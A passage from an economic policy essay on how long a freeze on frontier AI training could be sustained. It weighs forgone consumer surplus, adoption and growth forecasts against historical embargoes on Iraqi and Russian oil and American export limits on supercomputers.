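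These amounts are far larger than what consumers pay. The study cites an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025. In an earlier article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), two of the researchers estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue.

The $172 billion estimate could be too high, because the survey answers are hypothetical and people who take online surveys may use AI more than most. It could also be too low, because 12% of users refused even $500 and the researchers capped valuations at that amount. They also left out companies' profits and any effect on the pace of science. Half of all users in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month, so most of the estimated value comes from a minority of heavy users, who would probably notice a freeze first.

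The $183 billion surplus is a reasonable V for American consumers, but it is not the cost of a freeze, because a freeze would leave these models in use.

### How far existing models could still spread

Adoption still has a lot of room to grow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that 45% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 and 56% did in November 2025. Among workers, the share rose from 30% to 38% in the year to December 2025, so the number of users at work grew by about a quarter. Most of them use it lightly. In the March 2026 survey, only about half of users used AI for work, and the median user thought it supported 10% of their work.

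Buying a model is easy for a business, but getting its full benefit takes more changes than it does for an individual. A software team that writes code three times as fast but tests and approves it at the old speed will not release three times as many programs. It can get the rest of the benefit later from the same model by changing how it tests and approves code. Economists describe a J-curve for such technologies, in which measured productivity lags behind adoption while firms build the skills and procedures they need. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, Imas at first found gains in individual studies but not in national statistics. He revised this in March 2026 because new economy-wide figures had begun to show signs of gains.

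The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, described the same lag in Mint that autumn. He wrote that AI models had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, while his bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. He thought only a few customers could make full use of the newest models. If he is right, a is close to g for most businesses.

By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, and the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year had grown from about 950 to more than 11,900. This doesn't prove that adoption alone can drive such growth, because Anthropic kept releasing better models during the year. Its sales figures don't distinguish customers who found new uses for an old model from customers who bought more because a new model could do more.

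The consumer surveys allow a rough separation of growth in users from growth in value per user. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the yearly surplus rose by $56 billion. About $19 billion of that came from additional users at the old valuation, $31 billion from a higher valuation across the original number of users, and $5 billion from the two combined. Suppose a freeze in July 2025 had stopped all growth in value per user but had not affected growth in users. The surplus in March 2026 would then have been about $136 billion instead of $172 billion, a loss of roughly $37 billion a year after eight months. The true loss could have been smaller, since people also learn to get more out of a model they already have, or larger, if better models drew in some of the new users.

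From March to July 2026 the pattern reversed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that value per user fell slightly and that the whole increase came from new users, although developers kept releasing models. By the same reasoning, consumers would have lost almost nothing by July if a freeze had begun in March. Four months of survey data could easily be misleading, and the heaviest users may have gained even though the average user did not. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that ordinary users benefit from each new model in proportion to its capability.

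The next table applies the formula to the consumer figures. V is $183 billion and g is 58%, the growth in surplus from July 2025 to July 2026. The lower value of a applies if only the number of users keeps growing, by about a quarter each year. The higher value applies if users also keep finding new uses for old models.

| Year of freeze | Forgone consumer surplus if a = 25% | Forgone consumer surplus if a = 50% |
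|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 | $171 billion | $45 billion |
| 3 | $364 billion | $104 billion |

So in the first year, American consumers alone might forgo as much as the oil embargo cost in the earlier example, or they might not reach that total until the third year. The difference depends entirely on a, which nobody has measured.

A freeze would itself change a. Laboratories could serve customers with the chips they would otherwise use to train larger models. Companies could build products around a model without worrying that a better one would make their work obsolete in six months. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a group that proposes a pause on training, gives the example of chips with one particular model built in. These chips run the model fast but sell poorly because developers replace their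 leading models so often, and a pause would make them a better investment. But a freeze could also lower a if investors stopped paying for the data centres that existing models need to reach more people.

### Forecasts of growth

The surveys cover consumers over a single year. Forecasts for the whole economy differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Collis, one of the researchers behind the surveys, has compared three of these forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add at most 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, Tyler Cowen expected 0.5 and Goldman Sachs 1.5. The highest forecast comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push economic growth to 10% or 15% a year.

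In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to explode, but they call annual growth of 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% would make a country twice as rich by then, and 16.6% would make it ten times as rich. The higher rate is possible under standard growth theory, but AI would have to quickly automate work across the whole economy, including research. People would also have to keep spending their money on the automated goods, someone would have to buy all the extra output, and AI-driven cyber attacks would have to destroy little of it. Moll and Imas doubt that all of this will happen together, and they have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

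The next table compares the forecasts by applying them to a $31 trillion economy, about the size of America's, that would otherwise grow by 2% a year. It uses 4.5% for Moll and Imas and 12.5% for Amodei, and it treats a gain in productivity as an equal gain in output.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Extra output in year 1 | Extra output in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (upper limit) | 0.07 points | $22 billion | $68 billion |
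| Cowen | 0.5 points | $155 billion | $490 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | $465 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Moll and Imas | 2.5 points | $775 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Amodei | 10.5 points | $3.3 trillion | $11.2 trillion |

These are the gains from AI as a whole, and a freeze would forgo only the part that depends on new models. That part is probably small under the low forecasts. For example, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075, with growth returning almost to its old trend once adoption is complete. The projection is based on limited data about AI's first effects, so much of the gain could come from models that already exist. Double-digit growth requires machines that can do nearly all work, including most research. Those machines do not exist,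 so a freeze would forgo nearly everything they might have produced. Moving from a low forecast to a high one should therefore raise the estimated cost of a freeze by more than the table suggests, because both the total gain and the share forgone increase.

Even arguments against explosive growth can imply large gains. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an essay by an Oxford researcher, calls the high growth forecasts an illusion. It points out that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American economy, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. If that took ten years, it would add about 1.8 points to annual growth, which is more than Goldman Sachs expected.

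### Investment, share prices and the opposition they create

In the American debate, people who argue that a slowdown would be expensive usually point to spending on data centres. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that AI investment accounted for half of the roughly 2% economic growth in the year before September 2026. Estimates of AI's share of growth in 2025 range from zero to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about imports. Computers and components make up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of this equipment comes from Asia. National accounts count it as American investment when a company installs it, but then subtract it as an import. After that subtraction, economists at Goldman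 Sachs put the effect on growth at "basically zero", and the analyst Joseph Politano put it at 0.2 percentage points out of 2.2. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated AI's share at 39% for the first nine months of 2025, which she says is probably the maximum.

None of these numbers measures forgone value, because investment is spending in the hope of later benefits, and a freeze that made some of it unnecessary would save that money. Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. In the third quarter of 2026, builders in several parts of the United States could not find enough workers, and computer prices, which had fallen for decades, were rising at 13% a year, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.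 Investment in buildings other than data centres had been falling since early 2025. A freeze would let some of the workers now building data centres build other things, though not immediately, and not always in the same towns.

Existing investors would still lose wealth they already have. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports, or about 37 times its revenue for the year to September. Investors would not pay that much for a company whose products had stopped improving. The research firm New Constructs, which rejected the growth assumptions behind the price, thought Anthropic was worth $150 billion. If a freeze moved investors only part of the way towards that estimate, shareholders would lose hundreds of billions of dollars within days,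 long before users noticed the lack of better models.

Such losses would spread well beyond one company. NDTV reports that the companies in the S&P 500 have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, mostly at firms whose future depends on AI. Pension savers own many of these shares, and richer households have been spending some of their gains. Existing contracts would also create opposition to a freeze. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year of September. It made those commitments expecting growth, and its suppliers have borrowed and built because of them. Chip makers, some of which already forgo sales in China because of American export limits, would risk losing sales in another market.

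How much these groups lose depends partly on demand for the existing models. If it keeps growing quickly, data centres built for the models' successors will still have customers. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), the consultancy Capital Economics expects a retreat in AI investment to slow American growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services stays firm. It thinks countries that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would suffer more.

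Investors would therefore oppose the freeze most strongly when it began, or even when rumours of it started, because share prices would fall at once to reflect years of expected losses. People who bought shares after the fall would have less to complain about. The forgone value in the formula, by contrast, starts near zero and grows. A government that got through the first financial shock might find the freeze easier to keep for a while, then harder as people came to believe that they were missing something important.

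### Losing a service and never having one

People usually ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The difference is large and well established, and it is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about compensation rather than price. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50 a month to give up AI. That figure doesn't measure what the same person would pay to get next year's model instead of this year's, which is probably much less.

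In the earliest survey, from December 2024, the typical user would have given up AI for a month for about 52 cents, though the sample was small. By March 2026 the amount was over $11. Part of that increase came from better models, so a freeze beginning in December 2024 would have prevented that part. Nobody would have noticed or complained, because users would have gone on thinking that chatbots were worth about 50 cents a month.

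Support therefore won't necessarily fall as the formula implies, at least if the freeze begins early. Pacing rules would lack this advantage if they withdrew a model that customers already relied on.

The asymmetry protects a freeze only while the missing benefit stays vague, and an unreleased model can make that benefit specific. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians who had read them knew roughly what they would be missing if a freeze kept that model from them. OpenAI had also cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards. A freeze on training does not settle whether a company may sell a model it has already trained. If sales are banned too, people will see the model as something their government took away.

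Medicine would test the asymmetry hardest. Even the sceptical essay in The Korea Times predicts that some of AI's first benefits will be longer lives, through faster drug discovery and better care for chronic diseases such as diabetes. A freeze would not stop a drug already in trials, and researchers could still use today's models to look for others. The difficulty would come if researchers could name a disease, show that existing models had solved half the problem, and argue credibly that the next model would solve the rest. Patients would then know what they were waiting for, and some would know how long they had to live. Dementia is a plausible candidate because its treatment, according to the essay, lags far behind other areas of medicine, and because millions of families would follow every announcement.

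In Jones's calculations, this is also the benefit that keeps its value as people grow richer. Supporters of the training pause described in Mint suggest relieving the pressure by setting up scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could still use chips capable of training. Patients' groups could then ask for a specific exception, and governments could grant it without ending the freeze. Governments would have to make sure that a model trained to study proteins did not also become better at other tasks.

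## Oil embargoes on Iraq and Russia when the price rose

The value forgone under an oil embargo is roughly stable over a decade or two, as the argument from growing cost assumes, but it can change sharply within months. Brent crude, the North Sea oil whose price is a benchmark for much of the world, cost more than twice as much in 2000 as in 1998. In 2026 its price nearly doubled in twelve weeks, from $59.96 on 7 January to $118.35 on 31 March, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). The embargo in the earlier example, which withholds 2 million barrels a day, would cost $44 billion a year at the lower price and $86 billion at the higher.

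Both price jumps came while governments were restricting oil sales by a large exporter, first Iraq and later Russia. If cost alone decides how long an embargo lasts, enforcement should have weakened as the oil price rose and recovered as it fell.

### Iraq's legal and illegal exports

The United Nations Security Council banned trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait. A committee of the Council's members, called the 661 Committee after the resolution's number, supervised the embargo and made decisions by consensus. Iraq's oil production fell from 3.5 million barrels a day in July 1990 to about 350,000 barrels a day one year later, according to *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)*, an annex to the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group. From December 1996 the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil again. Buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and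 Iraq could spend most of the money on food, medicine and other approved goods.

Two investigations later used the records of Iraq's state oil marketing company to reconstruct the trade that bypassed these rules. One was by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. The other, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), was by the Independent Inquiry Committee, a panel led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the American central bank. The sales in the table's last column come from this panel, usually called the Volcker Committee, and the prices are approximate yearly averages for Brent.

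| Year | Brent, $ per barrel | Legal exports allowed | Oil sold outside the programme, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 24 | None from August | No estimate |
| 1991 | 20 | None | 334 |
| 1992 | 19 | None | 472 |
| 1993 | 17 | None | 405 |
| 1994 | 16 | None | 378 |
| 1995 | 17 | None | 423 |
| 1996 | 21 | None until December | 588 |
| 1997 | 19 | $2 billion per half-year | 665 |
| 1998 | 13 | Raised to $5.256 billion per half-year | 349 |
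| 1999 | 18 | $5.256 billion per half-year | 657 |
| 2000 | 29 | No ceiling | 1,379 |
| 2001 | 24 | No ceiling | 2,111 |
| 2002 | 25 | No ceiling | 2,484 |
| 2003 | 29 | No ceiling, until the war in March | 745 |

Legal exports came to about $64 billion over the life of the programme. In the last years before the war they ran at roughly $10 billion a year, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004).

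The last column gives the value of the oil. Iraq received less than half of that value in cash, because neighbours paid for much of the oil with goods or by writing off debts. The column leaves out two schemes that Iraq ran inside the programme from 2000. Iraq charged buyers of its legal oil an illegal surcharge and made suppliers of legal imports pay back about 10% of each contract. The Volcker Committee puts the income from these schemes at about $1.8 billion.

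Estimates of Iraq's total illicit income agree more closely than estimates of how much came from smuggling. The Volcker Committee estimated $10.2 billion of illicit income for 1997 to 2003, including $8.4 billion from smuggling. Christoff (2004), in *Observations on the Oil for Food Program and Areas for Further Investigation*, gave an American audit office's estimate of $10.1 billion for 1997 to 2002, but attributed only $5.7 billion of it to smuggling.

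### Whether the leaks followed the price

The embargo leaked from the start, first through Jordan, which bought more than 85% of its crude oil from Iraq in 1990. Two weeks after the Council imposed the ban, Jordan's foreign minister asked for relief and estimated the direct loss at $1.5 billion a year or more. Jordan's ambassador told the 661 Committee that "no State should be asked to commit economic suicide". The American president offered financial help, and the committee appealed to other states for more, but little arrived. In May 1991 the committee "took note" of Jordan's purchases, neither approving nor forbidding them, and Jordan went on buying until 2003.

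Oil was expensive for only a few months after the invasion of Kuwait, but Jordan kept buying Iraqi oil through the cheap years that followed because the embargo cost it far more than it cost the states that had voted for it. If the cost of a limit is high from the start and falls mostly on one participant, that participant may break the limit even if the cost never rises.

When embargo violations are measured in dollars, a rise in the oil price makes enforcement look worse even if the volume sold stays the same. Jordan's purchases of Iraqi oil were worth $653 million in 1997, $332 million in 1998 and $687 million in 2000, while Brent averaged $19, $13 and $29 a barrel. Most of that movement probably reflects the price, although the Volcker Committee warns that Iraq and Jordan did not tie their prices closely to the market.

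Other trade grew much faster than the price. Between 1998 and 2000 oil sales outside the programme rose by about $1.03 billion, and Jordan accounted for only a third of the increase. The rest came from Syria, Turkey and private traders, who had bought very little before. Part of the jump in private trade may be an artefact, because the oil company's records of it start in 1998. Turkey agreed a formal trade protocol with Iraq in January 2000. Syria negotiated one that May, and in November Syria and Iraq reopened a pipeline that had been shut since the early 1980s.

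The timing is consistent with the price being a cause, since the oil price had more than doubled by the time these governments signed. But from 2000 to 2002 sales outside the programme rose by 80%, even though the average price fell by about 12%. Sales to Syria alone rose from $197 million to $1.35 billion. If the price had been the main cause, the trade should at least have stopped growing. More likely, high prices helped persuade neighbours to set up routes, which were still worth using when the price fell from $29 a barrel to $25.

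Iraq also had more oil to sell. Its production rose from under 1 million barrels a day in 1997 to 2.5 million in mid-2000, so a large Syrian trade would hardly have been possible a few years earlier. Iraq sold crude to Syria for about $6 a barrel less than the authorised price, and Syria used it at home while exporting its own oil at the full market price. Syria gained only the discount, which a high oil price does not increase by itself, but a seller who earns more per barrel can afford a bigger discount.

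### Suffering, bad rules and doubt about the danger

The Council loosened the legal embargo because of hardship in Iraq, and the oil price had little to do with it. Iraq's output per person had fallen from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995, and 32% of its children were chronically malnourished in 1996. The Council offered the oil-for-food terms in April 1995, and Iraq refused them at first but accepted the next year. When the Council raised the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales in 1998, Brent was at its lowest price of the whole period and buyers elsewhere had plenty of cheap oil.

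Although the value of oil did not rise, the embargo's harm to Iraqi civilians built up for about five years, and people abroad could see it. The UN Security Council responded with an exemption, and some form of the embargo lasted more than six years after the exemption began. This is an encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to protect a limit on AI by making exceptions for medicine.

The exemption also let Iraq demand kickbacks on contracts for legal imports. In June 1998 the Council let Iraq use programme money to buy spare parts for its oil industry, and the inquiry points out that better equipment could also produce oil for smuggling. Relief for civilians explains the legal loosening much better than it explains the illegal trade, which grew rapidly after malnutrition had already fallen to about 20%.

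The rules made that trade easy. The UN kept inspectors at several of Iraq's main border crossings, but they could examine only cargo that belonged to the programme, while lorries carrying smuggled oil drove past. Iraq could choose its own customers, and it gave rights to buy oil to people it hoped would argue against sanctions. According to the Iraq Survey Group, about 30% of these allocations went to Russians, 15% to the French and 10% to the Chinese, whose countries all had a veto in the Council. The group had no direct proof that the people on the allocation lists received anything. Because decisions required consensus, Syria could block any inquiry into its own pipeline after it joined the Council in 2002.

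Fixing the rules improved enforcement, even late in the embargo and while oil was still fairly expensive. Iraq could collect its surcharge, which reached 25 to 35 cents a barrel in early 2001, only because the official price left buyers a wide margin. From October 2001 the United States and Britain refused to approve prices that left this margin, and Iraq issued its last surcharge invoice in September 2002. A multinational naval force, with some help from Iran, also reduced smuggling by sea over time. These successes were small compared with the overland trade, but they came in the embargo's second decade, when fatigue should have been at its worst.

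A third explanation is that governments stopped believing in the danger. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years, so members of the Council had little new evidence about whether Iraq was a threat. France, Russia and China abstained when the Council set up a new inspection body in December 1999, and in 2001 they resisted a British and American plan to bring all the border trade under UN control. A freeze that works has a similar problem, because it prevents the events that would have renewed support for it. But these three countries also had the most to gain commercially from Iraq, so it is hard to tell how much of their resistance came from doubts about the danger.

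No government said more about the threat from Iraq than the United States, so doubt about that threat cannot explain why it tolerated Iraq's oil trade with Jordan and Turkey. It wanted the friendship of both countries, and it objected to Iraq's trade with Syria. In early 2003, shortly before it invaded, the United States helped Jordan to buy 7.7 million barrels from an Iraqi terminal in the largest series of smuggling transactions of the programme. Saddam Hussein's government received almost $54 million, or about $7 a barrel, when Brent crude cost around $30. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007) notes that investigators in several inquiries questioned why the committee's members, including the United States, had not acted against such sales in ten years.

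The inquiry's explanation is that inaction encouraged others to copy the trade. Jordan's trade went unpunished, then Turkey's, and by 2000 Iraq and its neighbours felt safe enough to put their arrangements in writing. In the repeated game, the members never punished defection, so a defector lost nothing. The higher oil price made defection more attractive when it had been clear for almost a decade that there was no penalty.

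### Washington's waivers for Russian oil

The restrictions on Russian oil have always been looser than those on Iraqi oil. The United States, the European Union and their allies imposed them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. No UN resolution bound other countries to follow them, and China and India remained among Russia's largest customers. But the events of 2026 are a better test of the effect of price, because the price changed suddenly for a reason unrelated to Ukraine.

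Brent crude was near $73 a barrel on 27 February. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. On 5 March the United States gave Indian refiners 30 days to buy Russian oil already at sea. On 12 March it extended the permission to every country until 11 April, for cargoes loaded by 12 March. Brent settled above $100 that day for the first time since August 2022, as Lopez (2026) reports in *Trump administration temporarily lifting sanctions on Russian oil stranded at sea*.

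Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, called the measure narrow and short-term. It covered about 128 million barrels, according to Halper's *Trump administration allows for Russian oil sales as energy prices soar*. That would replace roughly six days of normal traffic through the strait. Washington gave up considerable pressure on Russia for a fairly small addition to supply. A government facing angry drivers may care more about being seen to act than about how much oil it adds.

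The European Union would not relax its sanctions. António Costa, the president of the European Council, called the American decision "very concerning", and President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine said it would help Russia pay for more weapons. European and American buyers faced the same world price, so the price alone can't explain why only the United States loosened its limit. Europe is closer to the war and has more to fear from Russia. In the repeated game, it had a larger L and held out against a similar rise in G. Procedure may also have mattered, because the Union needs a unanimous vote to change its sanctions, while the American Treasury can issue a licence quickly.

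Brent reached its highest settlement of the year on 31 March and was falling by the time the waiver lapsed on 11 April. Bessent said on 15 April that the Treasury would not renew the waiver because buyers had used up the oil it covered. Two days later, the Treasury renewed it until 16 May. According to The Kyiv Independent's *US renews Russian oil sanctions waiver for 1 month* (2026), Brent fell below $90 on the day of the renewal, after a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon and an Iranian statement that the strait was open. The price that day gave little reason to loosen the embargo again, but officials may have doubted, with good reason, that the fall would last.

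The waiver lapsed for a second time on 16 May, according to Indonesia Tribune's *US Reimposes Sanctions on Russian Oil as Waiver Expires Amid Iran Conflict* (2026). The Treasury extended it again later that month, but it lapsed for a third time on 17 June. At a G7 summit the day before, President Donald Trump said the United States had lifted sanctions because it did not want to impede the oil. He said it could soon restore them "because the oil is now flowing" through Hormuz, according to The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026).

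The president suspended the embargo when its cost rose and let it resume when the cost fell, although Russia had not become any more or less dangerous in the meantime. For a few months, policy toward Russia was then stricter than it had been before the suspension. Gnana and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Russia's oil windfall outlasts the US's wartime waiver*, report that the G7 committed to heavier measures against Moscow that June. In mid-September Trump signed the Graham Act, which threatened tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or gas.

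The recovery ended in October, when oil was expensive again and the US midterm elections were approaching. On 9 October the Treasury exempted Russian diesel from sanctions. On 15 October, with Brent at about $106, it extended a waiver for the Russian oil company Lukoil into 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027*, 2026). On 16 October Trump waived the new law's penalties before they took effect (Geo News, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*, 2026). Brent settled at $109.86 that day (EconoTimes, *Brent Crude Futures Fall After Trump Waives New Russia Measures*, 2026).

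The price in mid-October was not much higher than in mid-March, but the concessions were far larger. Miyares points out in *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn* (2026) that the earlier licences ran for 30 days and covered only cargoes already at sea. The diesel licence runs until April 2027 and covers sales anywhere in the world, including to new buyers. She calculates that the promised volumes equal less than two weeks of American demand. American law still bans imports of Russian energy, so the diesel will mostly go elsewhere.

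Something other than the price must explain the difference. Trump had been growing friendlier towards Moscow and more critical of Zelensky, and the election was weeks away rather than months. In March many people had hoped for a short disruption, but by October the International Energy Agency expected the oil shortage to last well into 2027. A government that expects the cost to stay high has less reason to grant waivers only 30 days at a time. Each waiver may also have made the next one easier to grant, as tolerating Jordan had made it easier to tolerate Turkey, but one year of events is too little to separate that effect from the other causes.

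The price then fell from about $110 at the start of November to $91.95 on 18 November, when rising American oil stocks led traders to expect a surplus, according to The Business Times' *Oil prices settle lower as traders weigh surplus supply outlook*. It ended the month at $95.66, still about $23 above its level before the war, according to EFE's *El brent cierra noviembre en 95 dólares, pero firma un descenso mensual* (2026). CNA's *Oil notches first weekly gain in November on supply fears* (2026) describes continuing attacks on tankers in the strait. A lower price will not automatically tighten the rules this time, because the diesel licence lasts until April whatever the price. What Washington does when the licence expires will show whether it still restores sanctions when oil becomes cheap.

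### Research on how sanctions age

Most statistical research on sanctions examines whether they change the target's behaviour. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, third edition, 2007) covers about 200 episodes and judges roughly a third of them at least partly successful. The successes tended to be shorter than the failures. The book advises governments to impose strong measures at once rather than tighten them gradually, because a target that has time to adjust finds other suppliers and customers.

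The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Governments normally lift sanctions once the sanctions have worked, so the long episodes are largely the ones in which the target never gave in. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013) avoided this problem by modelling only Iran. They estimated how its economy and politics respond over time to a loss of oil income, and found strong early pressure for political change that faded as the economy adjusted.

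Iraq's experience in the 1990s is partly consistent with this. Its economy did worst in the first six years of the embargo, and its output roughly tripled between 1996 and 2000, while the embargo was formally still in force. But most of that recovery came from oil that the UN had allowed Iraq to sell, so adaptation explains only part of it.

These findings concern the target of an embargo, whereas a mutual freeze on AI has no target, because its members each give something up and hope the others do the same. The findings on how third parties adapt still apply. The longer a limit lasts, the more time traders, neighbours and suppliers have to build routes around it, and a pipeline or chip-smuggling network remains after the temptation to evade the limit subsides. This is a reason to expect enforcement to get harder over time, even if the forgone value never grows.

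### Whether enforcement could recover if the value kept growing

The price of oil swings widely but has no lasting upward trend. Oil cost only about $5 a barrel more in 2003 than in 1990. Brent's record settlement price was $146.08, in July 2008. The highest price in 2026 was about a fifth lower, and lower still after inflation, despite a war in the Gulf and attacks on the main export route. A government that finds an embargo too expensive this spring can reasonably expect it to cost less within a year or two.

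Suppose a government will accept a cost of up to $80 billion a year. The embargo on 2 million barrels a day costs more than that only when oil is above about $110 a barrel. At 2026 prices, the government would have suspended the embargo for a few weeks around the end of March, restored it, and come close to suspending it again in October. The cost of the AI freeze in the earlier example, with slow adoption of existing models, passes the limit in the second year and stays above it.

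A suspension would also lower the cost of an AI freeze. Users would get the models they had been missing, and the forgone value would return to zero, but a renewed freeze would then hold back growth from a larger base. If laboratories caught up fully by the end of the second year and governments then renewed the freeze, the loss in the third year would be $200 billion. That is less than half the loss under an unbroken freeze, but it is four times the first year's loss and still far more than the government would bear. Governments would gain less time with each round of suspension and renewal.

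A temporary waiver can relieve pressure in the oil market, but a similar waiver for AI would be closer to a permanent concession. When the June lapse restored the American sanctions, refiners had already used much of the Russian oil sold under the waivers, and Russia had to find buyers for its next cargo under the old rules. A model that a laboratory trained during a 30-day waiver would still exist after the waiver expired, and anyone with a copy could keep running it. Governments could stop the next model from being trained, but they could not return the danger to its earlier level.

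If the value of frontier AI grows steadily, then, enforcement could recover only if something else changed. The government in the example could become willing to accept a higher cost, as the European Union was in March, perhaps because it feared what the next models might do. Exemptions could also lower the cost, as the oil-for-food programme did for a time.

The value forgone under a freeze might not seem to grow steadily to a government, because opinions about AI can swing as sharply as the oil price. If a celebrated product failed or AI shares collapsed, the forbidden models might seem worth little for a year or two, and a weakened freeze might regain support. That support would last until people changed their minds again, and by then the forgone value would have grown further.

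## American export limits on computers and encryption before 2002

Computers are a better test of the argument from rising opportunity cost than oil is, because their commercial value grew almost without interruption. The United States restricted exports of fast computers during and after the Cold War. It raised the maximum speed for export without a licence seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and the last limit was nearly a thousand times the first. It also took little more than three years to open exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

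We would expect this if the argument is right, but two other changes happened at the same time. The Cold War had ended, so the danger seemed smaller. Ordinary machines were becoming as fast as the forbidden ones, so the limits were harder to enforce. Either change could have loosened the controls even if the lost sales had never grown. Americans lost only sales under these controls, as they do under the present limits on selling AI chips to China. They would lose much more under a freeze on AI.

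### How the controls worked

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee in Paris that kept a common list of goods its members could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. Any member could block another member's sale. CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In a study for Congress, the economist Craig Elwell writes that one reason was that the allies were no longer willing to bear the economic burden (Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, dates the end to 1996). Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, members cannot veto each other's sales, and each decides for itself what to license.

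Exports of the first supercomputers were easy to control because the machines were large, few firms made them, and buyers needed the maker's help for years to keep them running. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that this changed in the late 1980s, when firms found cheaper ways to reach the same speeds.

Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations a second, although its real speed depended on the task. From 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, which could buy computers up to a certain speed without an individual licence.

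The table follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The first two rows give the general definition of a supercomputer, and the later rows give the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Starting point |
| Autumn 1993 | 1,500 | The old limit was outdated, and American firms should compete on equal terms |
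| October 1995 | 7,000 | Faster machines were widely available, and slower ones mattered little for security |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Computing had advanced, and both industry and national security would suffer without a change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Foreign firms sold similar machines |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Foreign firms sold similar machines |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | MTOPS was no longer a meaningful standard |
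| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors would soon be widely available |

The 1993 announcement set the definition of a supercomputer at 2,000 MTOPS. Japan, the only other large maker of supercomputers, protested and went only as high as 1,500, and arms control officials in Washington also lobbied for the lower figure. Until 2000, military buyers in Tier 3 countries had a lower limit than civilian buyers.

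### A limit that tightens by itself

As computers get faster, a fixed limit on their speed covers more of them. In 1992, a limit of 195 MTOPS applied almost only to supercomputers. By late 1997, many personal computers were faster than that, according to testimony to Congress by the Commerce Department's export bureau, BXA. The government therefore had to keep raising the limit to restrict only the same class of machine. A fixed compute threshold in a treaty to halt AI would have a similar problem.

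In the ten years to January 2002, the limit doubled 9.9 times. BXA used the rule of thumb that chips double in capability every 18 months, which implies 6.7 doublings over the same period, or about a hundredfold increase. About two-thirds of the rise in the limit, counted in doublings, therefore only kept pace with chips. The other 3.3 doublings were real loosening, and made the limit about ten times as high relative to the capability of an ordinary chip.

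Most of the loosening relative to chip speed came early. The limit had outpaced chip speed by about 2.5 doublings by January 1996, when the 7,000 limit took effect, but by only another 0.8 over the next six years. These figures may overstate the loosening, because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine, so ordinary servers gained speed faster than ordinary chips. But the rules for Russia and China had been stricter than the general definition in 1992, so the early loosening for those countries was greater than the table shows.

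### The alarm of 1997 and the Cox report

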